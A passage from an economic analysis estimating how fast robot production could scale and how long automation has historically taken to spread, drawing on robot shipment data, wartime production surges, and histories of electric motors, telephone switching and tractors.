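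The experiment bears most directly on Forethought's third factor, because office workers who moved into manual jobs would be novices too. The cell-culture result is moderately good news for them, since more than half of the participants learned the task within weeks from the internet alone, though the researchers had expected it to be hard without a teacher. But the 1.4 measures the improvement in the chance of completing an unfamiliar task, not in an experienced worker's output, so it can't be used in place of Forethought's factor of 2.

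### How much a human-level adviser could add

Better AI would prevent some of these failures. It would recommend the wrong materials less often than the 2025 models did, and it could watch a novice's hands through a camera and step in before a mistake ruined a week's work. The two AI trials are therefore weak evidence of the best that human-level AI could do.

The trials with human advisers are a better guide. Skilled consultants advised the Indian mills, so the 17% gain is a reasonable first guess at what the same few months of advice from human-level AI would bring. AI would differ mainly in being cheap and permanently available. A factory could have an adviser beside every worker on every shift for years, and none of these experiments tested anything like that.

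AI could also change which firms survive. Bloom and colleagues found that badly managed mills stayed in business because better ones couldn't expand, apparently for lack of managers' time. If AI could manage new plants, a well-run firm could keep growing and take customers from owners who refused advice. This seems a more promising way to improve average management than persuading each owner separately. The growing firm would still need new buildings and looms.

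A sector counts as transformed if its output doubles, so even a fifth of Forethought's estimate would be enough. If a factory that runs one shift a day added a second shift of newcomers who produced four-fifths as much as the regular staff, and better management added the 9.4% that the Indian mills achieved, its output would almost double (1.8 × 1.094 ≈ 2.0) without robots or new machines. The factory would also need twice as much steel, plastic and electricity. Most steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, so better instructions could raise their output only a little. Once many factories had added a second shift, further growth would have to wait for new steelworks, chemical plants and power stations.

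## How fast robots and their factories could be built

Even once AI could control a robot as well as a person can, someone would still have to build the robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), by Denain and Rivière, who also reviewed robots' abilities for Epoch AI, estimates how long that would take. They imagine a demand shock in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks and customers will buy as many as anyone can make.

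### Output and prices in 2025 and 2026

The table gives their estimates of world output before any such shock.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

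The trend for humanoids is the least reliable, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the machines for research or publicity. If it continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. The market research firm IDC expects shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030 (*From Task Execution to Value Creation*, 2026).

Output kept growing fast in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The firm counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Comparing the two periods suggests that shipments were doubling about every eight months, though one quarter is weak evidence.

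Other counts differ widely. A Chinese industry body claims that China alone shipped over 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year, but didn't disclose how it counted them (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). The research firm Smart Analytics Global puts the world total for the same months at 19,100 (WAM, 2026, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*).

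Few of these machines do factory work. By Counterpoint's figures, over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were used for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total. Theme parks, shops and reception desks accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, while factories and warehouses were still running trials.

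Small humanoids are already cheap. The Chinese firm Unitree sells its G1 from $13,500, according to *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире* (2026), and in June 2026 it cut the starting price of its smaller R1 from $5,800 to about $4,300, as Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reports. But the G1 is 127 cm tall, weighs 35 kg and runs for about two hours on a charge. Full-size models cost far more. UBTECH, which supplies car and electronics factories, sold 1,079 in 2025 for about 820 million yuan, or roughly $110,000 each including services, which is nearly four times the price Binder assumes under mass production.

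Production of ordinary factory robots may also be speeding up. China made 794,781 industrial robots in the first nine months of 2026, 29% more than a year earlier, according to 24 часа's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%* (2026). That already exceeds Epoch's world total for 2025, so the Chinese figure must include more kinds of machine than the arms Epoch counts. But at 29% growth a year, output would double in under three years rather than eight.

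### Earlier production surges

Denain and Rivière first examine how much faster manufacturers expanded output when a war suddenly created demand. In the table, a yearly multiplier of 2 means output doubled in a year. The last column shows the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it.

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
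| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Small camera-guided drones, world, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

By one estimate, a shock multiplies yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. The multiplier for the American rubber industry was far higher, partly because the industry started from almost nothing, and it still took four years to build with government money. The multiplier for drones was below this range, which is surprising because makers went from craft workshops to more than two million drones a year.

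Applied to robots, the range gives a doubling time of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. Denain and Rivière assume the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months. The 2026 figures are consistent with that starting point. Faster growth would then bring humanoid output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

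This calculation probably overestimates how fast humanoid output would grow. Doubling every nine months already means 2.5-fold growth a year, and multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold annual growth for three years in a row. None of the six industries reached 5.5-fold growth, and only American tanks and rubber exceeded 3.5-fold. If humanoid output grew as fast as shell production did, it would reach about 1 million a year by the end of 2030. It would reach 4.4 million at the pace of fighter planes and nearly 18 million at the pace of American tanks.

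Wartime production may be a poor guide to how fast robots could be built. Robot makers could be slower because they would have to persuade investors and suppliers, whereas governments could order car makers to build tanks. But they could also be faster, because a machine that could replace most manual labour would be worth far more to them than any product in the table, and they could afford to spend far more on removing obstacles.

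### Building and converting factories

Denain and Rivière's other method is to examine what might hold manufacturers back, beginning with the time it takes to build factories. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai produced trial cars eight months after construction began. With unlimited money, China could probably build a factory in 6 to 9 months at best, although 10 to 12 is more usual. Most Western countries need two years or more. Installing and testing the precision equipment and developing the production process matter more to the schedule than putting up the building.

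An American manufacturer can save time by converting a car plant instead of building a new factory. Conversion takes 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to switch its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles. Converting saves much less time in China, where building a new factory takes about as long.

Tesla is now trying such a conversion with its humanoid, Optimus. In early May 2026 it stopped making two car models in Fremont, California (Lambert 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*), and it removed the old lines in 46 days. On 21 October it announced its first production-quality robots. By then it had installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate (Owens 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Even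 on his forecast, the line will reach full output at least 17 months after Tesla stopped making the two models.

The causes of the delay are mostly technical. Lambert, relaying a report by The Information, says that Tesla was making several hundred robots a week in August, but that their hands were fragile and suppliers couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla also has to fix problems with about 10,000 parts and production details and cope with Chinese limits on rare-earth magnet exports, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). Denain and Rivière's 6 to 10 months is therefore better read as the time a converted plant needs to start production than the time it needs to reach full speed.

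Denain and Rivière estimate how much factory space the robots would need using RoboFab, a humanoid factory owned by the American firm Agility. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet, and Agility aims to make 10,000 robots a year there. Denain and Rivière assume it makes 6,000, or 0.09 per square foot, close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

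Denain and Rivière think about 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them may be much too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number per square foot, these plants would need nearly 800,000. They expect large plants to need fewer workers per square foot, but RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so nobody has tested either figure. A world that urgently needed robots could probably find 800,000 workers, since most of the jobs wouldn't require advanced skills.

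### Reducers and other parts

The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little torque, or turning force, and a reducer lowers the speed and raises the torque. With a ratio of 50 to 1, a motor spinning at 3,000 revolutions a minute turns the joint at 60, with nearly 50 times the torque. The gears have to fit very closely, because with a tenth of a degree of play in a shoulder joint, a hand 70 cm away can wobble by more than a millimetre.

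A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière base their estimate on a fairly simple design with six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 such humanoids a year. That is about eight times the rate of humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026. The true limit is lower because other machines also need these reducers.

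If more reducers were made, other parts would soon run short. Current supplies of torque sensors and joint-position encoders would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and supplies of servo motors would be enough for 4.5 million. These estimates may be too low, since manufacturers publish little about their output. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful enough not to limit production.

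Reducer makers could expand much faster than chipmakers, because their parts need accuracy of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. With a shock, they find a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. That range is their judgement, and reaching it in three years would require output to grow 2.2-fold to 3.1-fold a year, similar to the growth in American fighter plane production.

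Dexterous hands would make the shortage of reducers worse. Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Makers could avoid this by fitting simple grippers, which would be good enough for much warehouse work and light manufacturing.

### How many robots by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière consider factories and parts together and give the following yearly production rates for the end of 2030, three years after the shock.

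| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid estimates are lower than those based on past production surges because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. Robot arms may suit many factories better than humanoids, but there is no final estimate for them. An estimate based on past surges would put arms at between 2 and 9 million a year, up from 570,000 in 2025.

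These industries would be enormous, but about two billion people do manual work. If humanoid output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 to 10 million a year over the three years, factories would make about 7.5 million robots. If each did the work of four full-time employees, as Binder assumes, they could replace 30 million people, or 1.5% of manual workers. If they worked only as fast as people steering Arkhangelskiy's robot arm, each would replace one person, and the share would be 0.4%.

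By the end of 2030, robots could therefore have transformed some factories but not manual work as a whole. If output doubled every year after that, robots could do the work of a billion people by early 2035 on Binder's assumption, or by early 2037 if each replaced one person. Both dates are within ten years of the shock. Yearly output would have to reach about 180 million robots in the first case and 700 million in the second, compared with the 90 million cars the world makes now.

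### Todd's billion robots a year

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reaches a much higher estimate. He calculates that converted car factories could be making about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The 90 million cars made each year weigh about 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total, while a robot weighs about 80 kg. If the factories could produce half that weight in robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

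The result depends on measuring a factory's capacity by weight, which implies that a plant could make nine robots in place of each car. But a robot contains dozens of small motors, gears and sensors, which take more work per kilogram to make and fit than a car's body panels. Denain and Rivière's figures for floor space suggest about one robot per car. At that rate, the world's car factories would make about 80 million robots a year, and only if they all stopped making cars. That figure could also be far off, because it assumes that RoboFab will come close to its target.

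The parts data are an even bigger problem for Todd's estimate. Building a billion humanoids of the simple design each year would take six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times present annual output. To reach that level in five years, production would have to grow 4.6-fold every year, about as fast as American synthetic rubber production grew during the Second World War. The supply of torque sensors would have to increase 800-fold and that of servo motors 220-fold.

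Todd describes his numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates and warns that some input, such as a sensor, might become the bottleneck. He also says the expansion could take much longer. He calculates that if manufacturers couldn't use car plants, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year would take 17 years, with production doubling every year.

His cost estimate has held up better. He starts from about $100,000 per humanoid and assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, so a thousandfold increase would bring it down to about $10,000. At that rate, the rise from 10,000 robots a year to the 2026 level of about 60,000 should have cut costs by a little over 40%. One Chinese company's average price fell by 72% in two years, according to Delo's *Roboti bodo korenito spremenili gospodarstvo*, although a shift to smaller models could explain part of the drop.

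### Adding AI managers and robot workers

Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. Human-level AI could speed it up by designing production lines, tracing defects and helping suppliers improve their quality, the tasks now delaying Tesla. Todd guesses, without calculating it, that superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. Human-level AI would presumably speed it up less.

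China's record shows that Western firms could build factories much faster with present technology. If AI managers helped a Western firm build a plant in 8 months instead of 24, production would start 16 months earlier. In an industry that doubles its output every nine months, a lead of that length would mean more than three times the output at any given date. But AI engineers can't make concrete set faster, and a gear that has to last for years still needs long testing.

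They also can't lift trade barriers. Chinese firms shipped over 97% of the world's humanoids in early 2026, by Smart Analytics Global's count. In late July the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, quadrupeds and related parts, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). If the ban lasts, American factories may have to wait for American robot plants while Chinese output multiplies.

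Denain and Rivière also leave out robots that help build more robots. They expect these to speed up production only after the first few waves, because there would be too few of them before then. Even if the robot factories had 800,000 jobs, a fraction of the first few million robots could fill them. But replacing assembly workers would add little to output in the early years, because a shortage of those workers isn't what limits it.

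Robots would help more by putting up buildings around the clock and running extra shifts at the firms that make reducers, sensors and machine tools. The short payback time Binder calculated for machine shops suggests these suppliers could then grow very fast. They would still need time to install each new machine and get it making accurate enough gears.

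## How long past automation took to spread

By the mid-2030s, robot makers could in principle build enough machines to do much of the world's manual work, but the owners of factories, grids and homes would then have to install them. Mills, telephone companies and farms have faced similar choices, and most took decades to switch to machines that replaced much of their labour.

### The S-shaped curve

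Few people buy a new kind of machine when it first goes on sale. Purchases speed up as early users show what it can do, then slow down when only reluctant or badly placed buyers remain. On a graph, the share of users who have the machine rises in an S shape. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

*S* = 1/(1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *m*)))

where *S* is the share in year *t*, *m* is the year in which the share reaches one-half, and *b* sets the speed.

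In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches used this curve to describe how American farmers took up hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) uses his estimates to report that hybrid corn took 4 to 12 years to go from 10% to 90% use. That time equals 4.4/*b*, so *b* was 1.1 in the fastest case. At that speed, the ratio of hybrid to ordinary corn triples every year, and hybrid corn's share goes from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% in successive years. In the slowest case, each of those steps took three years.

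Most technologies have spread more slowly than hybrid corn. The table gives other figures that Manuelli and Seshadri collected.

| Technology | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 4–12 |
| A group of 21 innovations | 15 |
| Most of another 265 innovations | 15–30 |
| Basic oxygen furnaces for making steel | over 20 |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 |
| High-pressure coal power units | over 25 |
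| Steam locomotives | 54 |

On a logistic curve, going from 1% to 50% takes about as long as going from 10% to 90%. If a sector has automated 1% of its equipment when human-level AI arrives, it can automate half within ten years only if its 10-to-90 time is less than about nine and a half years. Only hybrid corn in the table spread that fast. A sector that starts at 10% can reach half in ten years with a 10-to-90 time of 20 years.

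Farmers could switch to hybrid corn without changing much else about their work, an advantage that Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) point out in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Counting users can make a technology seem more widespread than it is, since a firm with one robot counts as a user. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't follow the logistic curve when researchers measure how intensively people use them.

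### How long countries waited for new technologies

The curve begins when a country, industry or firm first uses a technology. The adoption lag is the time between the technology's invention and that first use. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

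A later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, covered 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones, in 139 countries. It put the average lag at 41 years and found that lags had become shorter. But developing economies used the technologies only about half as intensively as advanced ones. Poorer countries do catch up, and Comin and colleagues found that the gap between countries closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

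These averages are a poor guide to how long a rich country would wait for its first AI-controlled robots, because they start from the date of invention and include many countries that were poor or isolated when the technology appeared. AI software can reach most countries over the internet on the day its developer releases it, and the robots would travel by container ship. Adoption would take longer to spread from the first few users to the majority.

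### Electric motors in factories

A typical American factory of the late nineteenth century got its power from one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron shafts under the ceilings. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts had to turn even when only one lathe was in use. Owners often built upwards to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power each one needed rather than the order of the work.

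Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. According to Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They supplied about half by 1919 and over three-quarters by 1929. If adoption follows a logistic curve, a rise from 5% to half in 20 years means that going from 10% to 90% takes about 30 years.

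Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. That saved some fuel but left the factory otherwise unchanged. Much larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. Without shafts in the way, they could also install overhead cranes.

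In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David argued that owners were slow to make this second change because their old mills still worked, and for many years electric power didn't save enough to justify scrapping them. Expanding industries, which needed new plants anyway, switched first. Productivity growth in American manufacturing surged only in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's power station opened.

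### Telephone exchanges

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the US telephone network for much of the twentieth century. At first its operators connected every call by plugging a cord into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

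Feigenbaum and Gross chose this case because AT&T had few of the usual reasons to be slow. It had plenty of capital, understood automatic switching and made its own equipment. It also badly needed to automate, because calls became harder to connect as networks grew, and it needed more operators for every subscriber. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion. By the 1920s, AT&T was the country's largest employer, and more than half of its workers were operators. One forecast was that it would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

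AT&T's first 30 years of delay were partly due to poor machines. In pilot tests in the early 1900s, automatic switches neither saved much money nor improved the service. From 1907 the company tested the technology almost continuously, but the switches took about another decade to match human operators on speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T advised its regional companies to install automatic switches in large cities, expecting to need 70 to 80% fewer operators.

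The other problem was that AT&T had designed almost everything else around operators. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing, and helped callers who didn't know a number. Automating an exchange meant new telephones, directories and billing methods, and sometimes a new building. Customers had to learn to dial, and some resented having to do the operator's work. Callers in large cities were also used to asking for an exchange by name and then giving four digits, so AT&T printed letters on the dial to let them dial the first three letters of the exchange's name.

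Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain how such connections between tasks can block automation. A firm carries out several activities, and each needs its own task plus one task that all of them share, such as connecting calls. The cost of an activity is

*g* = 1 − ½*α*(number of its two tasks that are automated) − *β*(if both are manual or both automated)

Here *α* is the saving from automating both tasks, and *β* is the benefit of having two tasks that fit together. Suppose *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.15. With both tasks manual, the activity costs 0.85. Automating only the shared task raises the cost to 0.90, even if the machine is free. Automating both lowers it to 0.65, but the firm has to pay for machines in every activity. A firm may therefore go years without automating any of these tasks and then automate them all together.

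Once AT&T had worked out how to convert an exchange, it could repeat the process. A small city usually switched over all at once, after workers had installed the equipment and customers had received their new telephones. Yet dial service had reached only 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. A logistic curve through those two figures would take about 38 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work, but Feigenbaum and Gross think those events were too short to explain most of the delay.

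They find that city size explains much more. By 1940 AT&T or another company had at least partly automated telephone switching in 49 of the 50 largest cities in their sample, but in only 7% of those outside the largest 500. Automatic switches saved the most where there were many possible connections, and they became worth installing in small towns only after decades of better technology and growing demand. More than two-fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940. Santa Catalina had about 2,000 residents when it switched.

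AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so it may have felt less pressure to cut costs than a competitive firm would have. But the rules also rewarded investment in equipment, which the company could use to justify higher prices. Automation was just as slow in Britain and Australia, where state-owned postal services ran the telephones. Both countries opened their first automatic exchange in 1912. Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia in 1991.

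### Farm tractors

American farmers also seemed slow to replace horses. Only 4% of farms had a tractor in 1920, according to Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma*, and the number of tractors grew fastest after 1940. Farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Adjusted for inflation, tractors cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s, so many economists concluded that farmers should have bought them sooner. One of them, Sally Clarke, estimated that twice as many corn-belt farmers should have owned tractors in 1929 as did.

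Manuelli and Seshadri argue that most farmers were right to wait before buying a tractor. A tractor built in the 1950s was much better than one built in 1920, and by their index, average quality more than doubled. Labour was also cheap for a long time. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so low wages favoured keeping them. Real farm wages stayed roughly level from 1910 to 1930 and then halved by 1934. Between 1940 and 1950 they doubled, which gave farmers a strong reason to switch.

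To test this explanation, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year. In the model, farmers can get all the credit they need, need no time to learn and can rent tractors. Even so, the number of tractors rises about as slowly as it did in reality. If wages stay at their 1910 level, farmers in the model have about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s, and the shortfall is much larger if tractor quality stays at its 1910 level instead.

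The close match is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the model's parameters were chosen to reproduce the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960, and farm productivity was adjusted to match actual output every year. But the model wasn't fitted to the number of tractors in the years between, and it also follows the decline in farm employment fairly well. The model shows that adopting a technology slowly can be sensible, even if some farmers did lack credit or information.

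The model also shows why fast progress can make buyers wait. The cost of using a machine for a year is

*q* = *p* − (1 − *δ*)*p′*/(1 + *r*)

where *p* is its price now, *p′* is the price of an equally good new one next year, *δ* is the share of the machine that wears out and *r* is the interest rate. Take a $30,000 robot that loses a tenth of its value to wear, with interest at 5%. If robot prices stay the same, a year's use costs about $4,300, before electricity and repairs. If next year's price is $20,000, a year's use costs about $12,900, because the owner could have bought the same robot for much less by waiting.

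A firm that would save $10,000 a year with the robot would buy it in the first case and wait in the second. If the robot did about $260,000 worth of work a year, as Binder estimates, it would be foolish to wait. Fast-improving robots would therefore spread quickly in jobs where they save a lot of money, while buyers with less to gain might hold off for years.

Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* adds that early tractors could do only a few jobs. Farmers adopted them quickly for those jobs, but couldn't use them for others until manufacturers made more general machines. Total tractor adoption across all farms hides this pattern because it combines jobs for which a good tractor already existed with jobs for which none did yet.

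### Which of these delays AI would remove

Immature technology held back both switches and tractors. Human-level AI would shorten this delay because AI engineers could work on every fault at once, but they would still have to test each new version in use. AT&T took 30 years to turn an invention into a working system. Some of the equivalent delay for AI would be over before a ten-year test that starts when human-level AI arrives, since AI could already do the cognitive work. Robot hands might not be ready, though, and a robot that can carry boxes but can't connect cables would spread like the early tractors, quickly in a few jobs and not at all in the rest.

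AI might make labour cheaper rather than more expensive. If it took over office work first, many clerks would look for manual jobs and hold down wages there, much as the Depression held down wages on farms. Employers would then have less reason to buy robots. A building boom would push manual wages up by creating more work than people could do. Robots would also become cheaper as factories made more of them, and a robot costing a few dollars an hour would be worth buying even if wages fell considerably.

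Durable buildings and machines would still delay automation. A factory owner compares the full cost of a new plant with only the running costs of the old one, because the money spent building the old one is already gone. Suppose the old plant spends $80 per washing machine on wages, parts and energy, and a new automated plant would cost $90 per machine including construction. The owner will keep the old plant until it wears out. If robots cut the new plant's full cost to $60 per machine, the owner will save money by replacing the old plant immediately. AI can therefore overcome this delay where labour is a large part of the cost, but a hydroelectric dam employs so few people that automating their jobs wouldn't justify replacing it.

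Human-level AI would make it much easier to redesign a whole operation. Owners of steam-powered mills had to learn by trial and error how to design an electric factory, and AT&T needed dozens of separate innovations to make dialling work. AI could plan such changes together and adapt the plan to every site. It would also reduce the engineering cost per site, which should especially help small plants. Workers or robots would still have to move the machines, and the plant would lose output during the move.

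A shortage of skills should matter least, because AI could supply most of the missing expertise. After a city switched to dial service, its telephone company employed nearly 50% fewer operators than it otherwise would have, but more electrical engineers and mechanics. An AI could have done the engineers' office work immediately and guided the mechanics. It would have had more trouble winning over customers, who had to learn to dial their own calls and might not have liked doing so.

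Regulation was a minor cause of delay in these three cases, though AT&T needed approval for new prices and had to defend its job cuts before Congress. Human-level AI could prepare an application in minutes, but officials would still have to approve it. Mills and farms are among the easier places to install machinery, so their history probably understates how much regulation would slow a power line or hospital project.

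### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly but slowly. They expect AI's transformative effects to unfold "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

The path from invention to widespread use can be divided into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using those products, and organisations and laws then adapt to make good use of them. Earlier stages also depend on later ones, because developers learn what to fix only from real use. This is partly why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. A chess program can play millions of games against itself in hours, but a self-driving car has to be tested in real traffic, where a failure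 can kill someone.

Safety concerns slow adoption further, because a system can pass its developer's tests and then fail in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also list firms' unwritten know-how as an obstacle.

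In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI progress stays fast, because most of the obstacles lie outside the AI and better AI won't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI progress to stall, though many readers had taken disappointment with a new OpenAI model as support for their view.

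The guide also distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it, or may not use it for anything important. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that instant deployment makes AI seem to spread faster than it does, because people constantly have to decide whether to use something new.

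This history is good evidence about AI as a tool, because people need time to learn what a tool can do, trust it and rearrange their work around it. It is weaker evidence about an AI that can take over the whole job, since nobody then needs to learn to work with it in the same way. *Lab vs. Life* raises the similar objection that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas employers had to reorganise jobs around earlier technologies. Firms that moved quickly might also drive cautious ones out of business.

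Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people will and should continue to supervise AI, because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be profitable. They describe their view as being as much a recommendation as a prediction. Supervision would slow the spread of robots considerably if every few machines needed a person watching them, but employers could give it up once the machines became reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and more likely so if AI learns to improve itself.

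Their argument applies best where mistakes are dangerous or many organisations have to change together, as in hospitals and air traffic control. A warehouse owner who wants robots to stack boxes needs far fewer people to agree, so the argument doesn't show that every sector would need decades.

### Binder's replies and the AT&T test

Binder accepts that working technologies take time to spread, but argues that this can delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. The three cases mostly support him, because motors, automatic switches and tractors all eventually took over. But the delays were far longer than the "few years" he allows for. None of the three technologies reached most of its potential users within ten years of first use.

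Technologies can also stop spreading. Manuelli and Seshadri report that nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from under 4% in 1971 to about 20% in 1990, and then stayed there. Oil had become cheaper again, and there was no permanent storage for the plants' waste. Robots might likewise spread to only a fifth of the factories in a country that found them dangerous or unpopular, although Binder would expect that country to face pressure from rivals that automated further.

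Binder also says that people have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how much people use generative AI and how expensive computers were. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of all work hours. Those figures are old and describe software that anyone can open in a browser, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a factory would install a robot.

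His more interesting reply is that AI workers would spread the way skilled labourers enter an economy. AT&T's history is a good test of this, because the company employed very large numbers of telephone operators and wanted to automate their job. If it could have bought robots with human-level AI in 1919 and put them in the operators' chairs, a robot could have listened to the caller, plugged in the cord, timed the call and written the ticket. Customers would have kept their old telephones and directories, and would not have had to learn to dial.

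Most of the reorganisation that delayed AT&T would therefore have been unnecessary, because it was needed only since the switch connected calls differently from a person. In the model with *α* and *β*, a robot that works like a person fits with the manual tasks around it, so automating the shared task alone no longer raises costs. Small towns could also have benefited early. A switch needed many subscribers to pay for itself, but a single robot operator could have offered night service in towns too small to pay for a night shift.

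Binder's assumption that one robot does the work of four people holds only where the work can continue around the clock. The telephone industry had nearly 190,000 operators in 1930, and most calls came during the day. To handle the busiest hours, AT&T would have needed roughly one robot for each operator on duty, even if the robots could also work all night.

Managers would also have needed convincing. The heads of AT&T's regional companies doubted that the switches were reliable or would save money, even though AT&T's own engineers backed them. Unlike an experienced operator, a new kind of machine had no track record. But robots have an advantage over human recruits because they can all run the same software. If they had worked well for a year in Norfolk, managers in Chicago would have known a lot about what to expect.

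Replacing the operators with robots would also have brought smaller gains than automatic switching, because the robots would have had to reach across the same crowded switchboards, much as the first electric motors turned the same old shafts. A firm might replace its workers with robots within a few years but take much longer to rebuild around the robots. Robots taking over most of a sector's stations would be enough to meet the test for automation, but doubling output would usually also require more machines and more space.

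The comparison with skilled labourers is therefore weaker the more a site has to change before a robot can work there. A robot that could walk up to any station and start work would avoid most of what delayed AT&T, but BMW had to prepare its factory for Figure's robot.

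## Robots and AI in factories today

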